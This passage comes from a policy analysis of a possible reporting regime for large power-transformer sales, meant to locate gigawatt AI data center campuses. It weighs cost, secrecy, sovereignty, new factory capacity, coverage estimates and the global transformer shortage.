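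The comparison with the Nuclear Suppliers Group fails in several respects. Much of the equipment on its trigger list has hardly any use outside the nuclear industry, whereas most large transformers serve ordinary grids. Nuclear exporters can rely on inspectors to examine the buyer's site, and AI has no equivalent inspectorate. The nuclear group first met three decades before China joined, but Chinese makers already dominate transformer manufacturing, so a transformer group would start without the largest exporter.

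The biggest problem with copying the Nuclear Suppliers Group is that it controls exports. Export controls made sense when the main worry was that countries without nuclear industries would acquire weapons. But the largest AI sites are in the United States and China, which both make large transformers. A similar group could record every transformer that crossed a border and still miss a gigawatt campus in either country if the campus used domestically made ones.

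Transformer reporting is easier than nuclear export controls in one way, because a transformer maker would only have to report a sale, while a nuclear exporter may have to give one up. A new exporter should therefore lose less by joining, unless its customers leave for a maker that doesn't report.

### Cost

Companies already complain about the cost of the August order. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that industry groups support the order's aim but object to restrictions based on geography instead of what equipment does. A reporting rule could avoid the objection to geography by covering equipment according to its rating and voltage, so that it applied equally to JSHP, CG Power and Hitachi Energy.

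The paperwork would be cheap. The United States consumed 175.8 GVA of transformer capacity in 2023, or about 1,170 transformers if they averaged 150 MVA. At $1,000 per report, a generous estimate for a form that copies details from a contract, reporting would cost about $1.2 million a year. At recent European prices, the transformers would have cost more than $5 billion.

Delay is the more serious problem. If the earlier estimate for a gigawatt campus is right, a month's wait for an export license could cost its owner around $400 million. Governments can largely avoid this by processing the license while the factory builds the transformer, which takes many months. A report filed at the time of the order would cause no delay, which is a good reason to prefer reporting over licensing wherever a government doesn't intend to block sales.

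### Secrecy

An agency can keep makers' figures from their competitors, as the American trade commission does. The buyers' objection is harder to meet, because a list of large transformers and their addresses would help saboteurs, and a damaged unit can take years to replace. The agency could reduce the danger by storing the addresses separately from the technical details and letting few people see both. It would also need to list only the sites above a certain size, many of which anyone can find on a satellite image.

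Under a treaty with China, neither government would send the other a list of its power-hungry military sites. Each could instead keep its own records and open particular files to inspectors who had grounds to ask. But a government would probably refuse to sign unless it could withhold military orders, and it could then use that exemption to hide an AI campus. Careful handling of data doesn't solve this problem, so transformer reports are a poor way to find a treaty member's military sites.

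### Sovereignty

India or Turkey might reasonably ask why a foreign body should examine their companies' sales, especially one led by countries whose own makers compete with those companies. Letting each government collect its own makers' reports would address part of this concern. The Indian government could gather reports from factories in India and share only orders above an agreed size. In return, it would receive the same information about foreign makers' orders for sites in India. India would gain something from this exchange because Hitachi Energy, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy also sell to Indian customers.

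An importing country can also act alone by setting conditions on equipment that enters its territory, as the United States did in August and as India does for Chinese-owned bidders. If an American rule required the buyer of every large transformer to declare where it will be installed, the rule would cover units from Ankara, Bhopal or Changwon and would not require the cooperation of the Turkish, Indian or Korean government. However, it would work only for sites in the United States. For a campus in the Gulf with transformers from China, the authority would need the consent of at least one of the two governments, and it has little to offer either in return.

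## How fast the spread reduces what reports reveal

New transformer factories reduce a reporting regime's coverage slowly. If reporting makers had 60% of the world's capacity in 2025, the expansions due by 2028 would lower their share by only about two percentage points. The drop is small because capacity is growing by a few percent a year and some of the new plants belong to makers that might report. Buyers can switch to existing non-reporting factories much faster than anyone can build new ones, and one large maker's decision to join the regime can outweigh several years of construction.

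### Announced, working and accepted capacity

Announced capacity is what a company says its factories could build in a year. Working capacity is what its machines and trained staff can produce. Accepted capacity is the part of working capacity that buyers will trust for a given size and voltage. Only accepted capacity counts toward coverage, because a buyer can't evade reports by ordering from a factory that can't yet build the transformer.

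Announced capacity can grow quickly. Atlanta Electricals, an independent Indian maker, went from about 16 to 63 GVA a year in 18 months, according to its *Q3 & Nine months FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Its growth and CG Power's total 105 GVA, more than the 90 GVA that Rystad counted worldwide in 2025. The periods overlap only partly, but Rystad has probably discounted the companies' figures or waited to count the capacity until the plants were working.

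Atlanta built 13.5 GVA in the nine months to December 2025, an annual rate of 18 GVA, or 29% of its stated capacity. Its newest plant had completed one transformer by then.

Established factories can also produce more. Khalid (2026) estimates in *The Global Transformer Investment Boom*, written for the research firm PTR, that the world's factories for large power transformers run at nearly 70% of capacity and will approach 80% by 2030. That change alone would raise output by about 14%, which is more than Rystad expects new plants to add to capacity by 2028.

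### Why a new factory takes years

Some of the delay comes from the factory's equipment suppliers. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* that specialized production equipment can take two to four years to arrive, especially for large power transformers. A company that orders winding machines and drying ovens today might not have all of them until 2030.

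Staff are another constraint. Each large transformer has its own design, and BloombergNEF analyst Eva Gonzalez Isla told pv magazine that training engineers for this work takes time. Hitachi Energy's new plant in South Boston, Virginia, will need about 825 people, nearly as many as the 850 who already work at the site. Other parts of the grid industry will compete for the same workers. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development* estimates that about 8 million people worldwide build and run grids and that the industry will need at least 1.5 million more by 2030.

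A maker moving up to a higher voltage also needs a larger test hall and must prove its designs. Factories run routine tests on every transformer, while a type test checks one unit as representative of a whole design. Buyers may also ask for a short-circuit test, in which a laboratory connects the transformer to a very strong supply with one winding shorted. If the transformer's impedance is 12%, the current reaches about 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8 times its normal value. The force on the windings grows with the square of the current, so it reaches about 70 times normal. If a winding shifts or bends, it has failed, and the maker may have to redesign it.

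A 300 MVA transformer with that impedance draws 300 ÷ 0.12 = 2,500 MVA during the test, far more than an ordinary factory's supply can provide. Makers therefore have to send the unit to one of the few laboratories with enough power. The test is rare at the top voltage. ABB, whose transformer business is now part of Hitachi Energy, described a 315 MVA single-phase unit from its Indian factory as the first 765 kV transformer in the world to pass. Utilities had been running lines at that voltage for decades, so they must have accepted many transformers based on calculations and the maker's record. The test is more important for a new maker, which has no such record.

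Buyers' approval comes last. Atlanta's management says qualifying for Indian power-sector tenders takes 12 to 18 months. Some of these delays overlap, since a company can train winders while it waits for machines, but it cannot test a transformer before building one.

The broker Patrick Tarver thinks approval is the main bottleneck. He told POWER that there is no real shortage, and that utilities' vendor lists and layers of management keep other suppliers from reaching the people who decide. He sells transformers from such suppliers, so he has an interest in this view, and POWER notes that his claim is difficult to check. But if he is even partly right, utilities could quickly increase accepted capacity by changing their lists, without any new factories.

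### Atlanta's move from 220 to 400 kV

Atlanta had built transformers only up to 220 kV before its recent expansion. Its plant at Vadod, in Gujarat, is designed for units of up to 500 MVA and 400 kV. The company's progress there gives a rough idea of how long it takes a manufacturer to move from 220 kV to 400 kV.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 or later | Construction begins at Vadod |
| July 2025 | The plant starts production |
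| October 2025 | Atlanta announces an order that includes 315 MVA, 400 kV transformers |
| January 2026 | Management says it will take no more 400 kV orders until it has built the first unit |
| April 2026 | Power Grid Corporation approves the plant for up to 400 kV, with conditions |
| By March 2027 | Atlanta plans to complete its first 400 kV transformer |

BNC Power Projects placed the October order for a site at Pugal, and it was worth Rs 183.54 crore (about $20 million), including smaller transformers and a reactor (Dey, 2025, *Atlanta Electricals Secures INR 183.54 Crore EHV Transformers Order*). Four units of 315 MVA could carry the load of a gigawatt campus, so the order would take Atlanta into the size class that matters for AI sites.

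Power Grid's approval came within two years of the start of construction, according to Energetica India's *Atlanta Electricals Secures PGCIL Approval for 400 kV Transformer Manufacturing* (2026). The approval doesn't yet make Atlanta a capable maker at 400 kV. The company still has to meet the qualifying requirements for such transformers and complete a short-circuit test before it can enter Power Grid's large tenders, according to Power Line's *Atlanta Electricals secures approval from POWERGRID* (2026). Delays at Power Grid had pushed the audit from November to January.

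In May the new plants were still running well below capacity. Vadod had run at about 39% of capacity in the fiscal year to March, and the newest plant, Atlanta Trafo, at nearly 15%, according to SolarQuarter's *Atlanta Electricals strengthens position in India's high voltage transformer market* (2026). Atlanta plans to build a 765 kV prototype at Atlanta Trafo by March 2027. In August it won another large order, worth Rs 194 crore, but Business Standard's *Atlanta Electricals receives order of Rs 194 cr from APTRANSCO* (2026) lists the units as 160 MVA at 220/132 kV, the class Atlanta already had experience with.

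Atlanta quotes about 18 months for a 400 kV transformer and nine or ten for a 220 kV one. If its first 400 kV unit passes the short-circuit test in early 2027 and orders follow immediately, the next deliveries would come in late 2028, more than four years after construction may have started. The test could also go badly. Sahi's *Atlanta Electricals Q1 Standalone Net Profit Rises To ₹53.1 Crore*, a page for investors, reports that in May a distribution utility in Bihar barred the company for two years over observations from short-circuit tests. Atlanta is contesting the ban, which applies only to utilities in that state.

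Foreign utilities would also require their own approvals. Atlanta's first significant export order, in late 2025, was worth only Rs 20 crore. A developer in a hurry to build a gigawatt data center campus would be relying on a maker with few or no 400 kV units in service.

### New capacity and the incumbents' American plants

According to Power Peak Digest, Rystad expects nearly 200 GVA of new capacity in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure, and capacity growth of over 10% between 2025 and 2028. Ten percent growth from 4,700 GVA would add 470 GVA, leaving about 270 GVA for 2027 and 2028 together. The United States should account for 35–40% of the additions, or 165 to 188 GVA. Western Europe is also adding capacity, and Europe as a whole plans more than 50 GVA.

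The American figure looks ambitious. Khalid puts current North American power transformer capacity at about 200 GVA, so the additions would nearly double it in three years. Rystad Energy also expects the United States to lead in 2026, although none of the incumbents' three biggest American projects will produce anything that year.

| Plant | Owner | Investment | Transformers | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
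| Charlotte, North Carolina | Siemens Energy | $150 million, since increased | Large | Early 2027 |
| South Boston, Virginia | Hitachi Energy | $457 million | Large | Second half of 2028 |
| Gallman, Mississippi | Hitachi Energy | $528 million | 10–160 MVA, up to 230 kV | 2029 |

Siemens Energy's Charlotte plant is a year late. When the company announced it in February 2024, the first transformers were due in early 2026. By June 2025 the date was early 2027, according to *Siemens Energy Targets US Transformer Production in 2027, Can Further Expand Factory* (Steitz, 2025). Manufacturing Dive reported that the original plan was to make 24 large transformers a year at first and 57 at full capacity. At 300 MVA each, that would be about 7 GVA a year, rising to about 17. Siemens Energy has since decided to enlarge the plant as part of a $421 million statewide expansion, according to the City of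 Charlotte's *Siemens Energy Expands Operations in Charlotte, Creating More Jobs* (2026).

Hitachi Energy planned to start construction at South Boston before the end of 2025, a spokesman told Manufacturing Dive, but it broke ground on June 29, 2026 (Hitachi Energy, 2026). *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory* (Behr, 2025) gave the second half of 2028 as the start of operations, and the plant won't reach full output immediately. The company keeps its capacity confidential. If South Boston costs as much per GVA as the original Charlotte plan, it will add about 52 GVA a year.

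According to 吳 (2026), in *日立能源豪擲逾 5 億美元 美國最大投資落腳密西西比州*, Gallman is the largest of the three by cost and Hitachi Energy's largest investment in the United States so far. Construction was due to begin in late 2026. The plant will build mainly smaller units, so it will do little to improve coverage of the largest ones.

GE Vernova's main contribution is Prolec GE's Goldsboro factory, with an output of about 200 medium transformers a year, or 10 GVA if they average 50 MVA. At full output, Charlotte, South Boston and Goldsboro would together contribute about 80 GVA, less than half of what Rystad expects from the United States, though the Charlotte enlargement will raise this somewhat. Much of the rest must come from independent makers. HD Hyundai and Hyosung are expanding in Alabama and Tennessee, Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million in Georgia to raise output by 70%, and Delta Star is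 enlarging a Virginia plant that will build units of up to 200 MVA. According to Khalid, WEG is also building a plant in Mexico for transformers of 250 to 600 MVA, which would be a second independent source of campus-sized units close to the American market.

### How far coverage falls by 2028

Suppose, as an illustration, that reporting makers held 60% of the world's 4,700 GVA in 2025, or 2,820 GVA. Of the 470 GVA due by 2028, let 170 go to reporting makers' plants in the United States and 300 to makers that don't report. Coverage in 2028 is then

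(2,820 + 170) ÷ (4,700 + 470) = 2,990 ÷ 5,170 ≈ 57.8%

With the same guesses as before for the other steps, the chance of finding a buyer who uses one maker and isn't evasive falls from 43% to 42%.

The general formula explains why the fall is so small. If capacity grows by a fraction g, and reporting makers build a share s of the new capacity, coverage changes from c to c′:

c′ = (c + g × s) ÷ (1 + g)

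Coverage falls only if s is smaller than c, that is, if reporting makers have a smaller share of the new plants than of the old ones. Even if reporting makers build none of the new plants, growth of 10% reduces coverage by at most an eleventh of its starting value. At the pace in the example, coverage would take about 17 years to fall from 60% to 50%.

Chinese makers have about 60% of world capacity, so a regime without them could not start at 60%. The table therefore repeats the calculation for lower starting points and for less construction by reporting makers.

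| Coverage in 2025 | 2028, if reporting makers add 170 GVA | If they add 80 GVA | If they add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 40% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The bottom row is closest to a regime of the three incumbents alone, and there the new American plants slightly raise coverage.

These figures assume that buyers accept all the new capacity for large transformers as soon as it opens, but Atlanta's experience suggests they won't. If buyers accepted only 100 of the 300 GVA built by other makers before 2029, coverage in the first example would be 2,990 ÷ 4,970 ≈ 60.2%, about where it started. The reporting makers' plants may also be late, and South Boston will have been producing for at most a few months by the end of 2028.

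For sites in the United States, new factories could make the regime more useful. Suppose factories that serve American buyers can supply 180 GVA a year, and the incumbents own 30% of this, or 54 GVA. If incumbents add 70 GVA and other makers add 60 GVA, the incumbents' share rises to 124 of 310 GVA, or 40%. The gain would be smaller if Siemens Energy's Charlotte plant replaced transformers that the company now ships from its factories abroad.

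### Membership and new factories

Membership decisions change coverage more. No source gives the total capacity of the Korean makers, so suppose they have 5% of the world's capacity, or 235 GVA, and build 50 of the 300 GVA that goes to makers outside the regime.

| Reporting makers | 2025 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Original members | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| Original members and Korean makers | 65.0% | 63.3% |

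If the Korean makers joined in 2028, coverage would rise by 5.5 percentage points, two and a half times the drop caused by three years of construction. The effect would be greater among the largest transformers for North America, where HD Hyundai alone has about a quarter of the market.

The contrast is sharpest at 765 kV. There are no public capacity figures for this class, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose Korean makers have 50% of the capacity that American utilities accept, the incumbents 30% and others 20%, and that HD Hyundai's second Alabama plant raises the total by a tenth. Coverage would fall from 30% to 27% under a regime limited to the incumbents, and rise from 80% to 82% under one that included the Korean makers. Once the plant opened, including the Korean makers would therefore add more than 50 points of coverage, compared with the change of two or three points from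 the plant itself.

None of this helps much against evasive buyers, who need only one willing maker. If five capable makers are outside the regime and each has a 30% chance of accepting a secretive order, adding a sixth lowers the chance that all refuse from 17% to 12%. If fifteen are already outside, adding another makes almost no difference. Makers in China, Turkey and India have built large units for years, so most of the spread that matters for these buyers has already happened.

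### Faster changes in trade

Trade can shift without new factories, because a maker with free capacity only has to find a foreign customer. Europe's imports of Turkish power transformers have grown nearly eightfold since 2015, or roughly 23% a year, while world capacity has grown by 2–3% a year. Eightfold growth from a small base can still leave a supplier with a modest share. If Turkey supplied 3% of Europe's purchases in 2015 and Europe's total purchases have since doubled, Turkey's share today would be about 12%.

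Korea's gains in the United States are easier to measure. Its share of American substation equipment imports rose by 11 percentage points in five years, or 2.2 points a year. In the first example above, new factories reduced coverage by only 0.7 points a year. If makers that don't report gained market share at Korea's rate, a region that had bought 80% of its transformers from reporting makers would buy 69% from them five years later.

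The shortage probably encouraged this shift, because a buyer in a hurry depends on spare capacity. Khalid reports that North American factories are working near their limits while Asia has most of the world's capacity. Suppose reporting makers have 60% of capacity and use 85% of it, and other makers use 47.5% of theirs, so that the average is 70%. Reporting makers then have 9 points of spare capacity and the others have 21. A developer who takes the first open slot has a 30% chance of choosing a reporting maker, half of what the regime's coverage would suggest. (The real difference in spare capacity is probably smaller for large units, because Korean factories are very busy too.)

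### When the shortage may end

Estimates of current waits vary. Rystad's figures for Europe and North America, as reported by Power Peak Digest, are more than two years for units of 100 MVA and above, and three to six years in some cases. Wood Mackenzie's survey found an average of 128 weeks, about two and a half years, for American power transformers in the second quarter of 2025. According to pv magazine (2026), analysts at the accounting firm PwC put waits for high-capacity units at up to four years. Khalid's figures are the longest, at four to five years in Europe and six to seven in North America. Much of the disagreement probably comes from comparing averages with the longest quotes.

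Rystad is the most optimistic. In May 2026 it said that prices and waits had largely stopped rising and that the longest waits could ease within 12 months. Khalid expects a shortage of large power transformers until at least 2030, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reported in July that few people in the industry expect relief before the end of the decade. Atlanta's chief operating officer, whose company has just quadrupled its own capacity and would benefit if prices held, told investors in January that new capacity would not put pressure on prices for at least three or four years.

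These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because waits can get shorter while demand still exceeds what local factories can build. Wood Mackenzie's estimate of the American shortfall in power transformers fell from 30% for 2025 to 15% for 2026, which is consistent with a shortage that is easing but not over. Orders may also overstate demand. The Next Web reports that buyers are reserving factory slots before their projects have approval, and that some may be booking with several suppliers at once. If they cancel the duplicates, order books could shrink quickly.

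Gonzalez Isla told pv magazine that some factories had closed during a decade of flat demand and that makers are now cautious about investing. Siemens Energy board member Tim Holt told Steitz that the current boom should outlast the usual two or three years. If makers hold back, the shortage will last longer, but coverage will fall less because fewer new plants will open.

Double bookings could help an authority in the meantime, if makers had to report reservations as well as sales. At a coverage of 0.6, a buyer who reserved slots with two independently chosen makers would appear in at least one report 84% of the time. But the authority would have to discard many reservations for campuses that are never built. A reservation may also omit the site, as HD Hyundai's framework contract does. Melles says Hitachi Energy uses both framework agreements and contracts that reserve capacity.

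The end of the shortage would have mixed effects on monitoring. Reporting makers would have open slots again, so more ordinary buyers would go to them. In the example with unequal spare capacity, the chance that a hurried buyer chose a reporting maker would rise from 30% back to 60% if all factories ran at the same rate. But makers outside the regime would also need work, and a company with idle winders has more reason to accept an order from an anonymous customer. If the chance that each of five outside makers would accept such an order rose from 30% to 50%, the chance that all five would refuse an evasive buyer would drop from 17% to 3%.

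Shorter waits would also give the authority less warning. If the wait fell to one year, a developer could order transformers after construction had started, when satellite images would already show the site.
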